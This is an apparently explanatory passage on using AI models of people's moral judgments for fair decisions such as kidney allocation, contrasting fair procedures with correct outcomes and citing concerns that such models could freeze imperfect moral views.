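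The models could also help people make decisions fairly. A hospital with one kidney has to decide who gets it before philosophers agree on what is good. It might use a model of what patients, donors and doctors would recommend after learning the facts, on the grounds that people who live under a policy should have a say in it. Dale and Saad think the right standard may depend on what is at stake. An assistant that affects only its user could follow that user's preferences, and a system acting for a company or a democratic body could combine the preferences of the people with a stake in the result. For systems that could shape humanity's whole future, they favour something like a parliament of different moral views over relying on any one view.

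A fair procedure can give the wrong answer. A doctor who thinks patient B should have received the kidney can say, "This was a fair way to decide, but we made the wrong choice." If the procedure defined the good, this statement would be a contradiction. Sparks worries that machines trained to copy people's moral judgments would freeze the views of imperfect people at one time and place. A hospital that treats its model as a way of consulting people can ask them again in five years and listen to those who think the last answer was a mistake.
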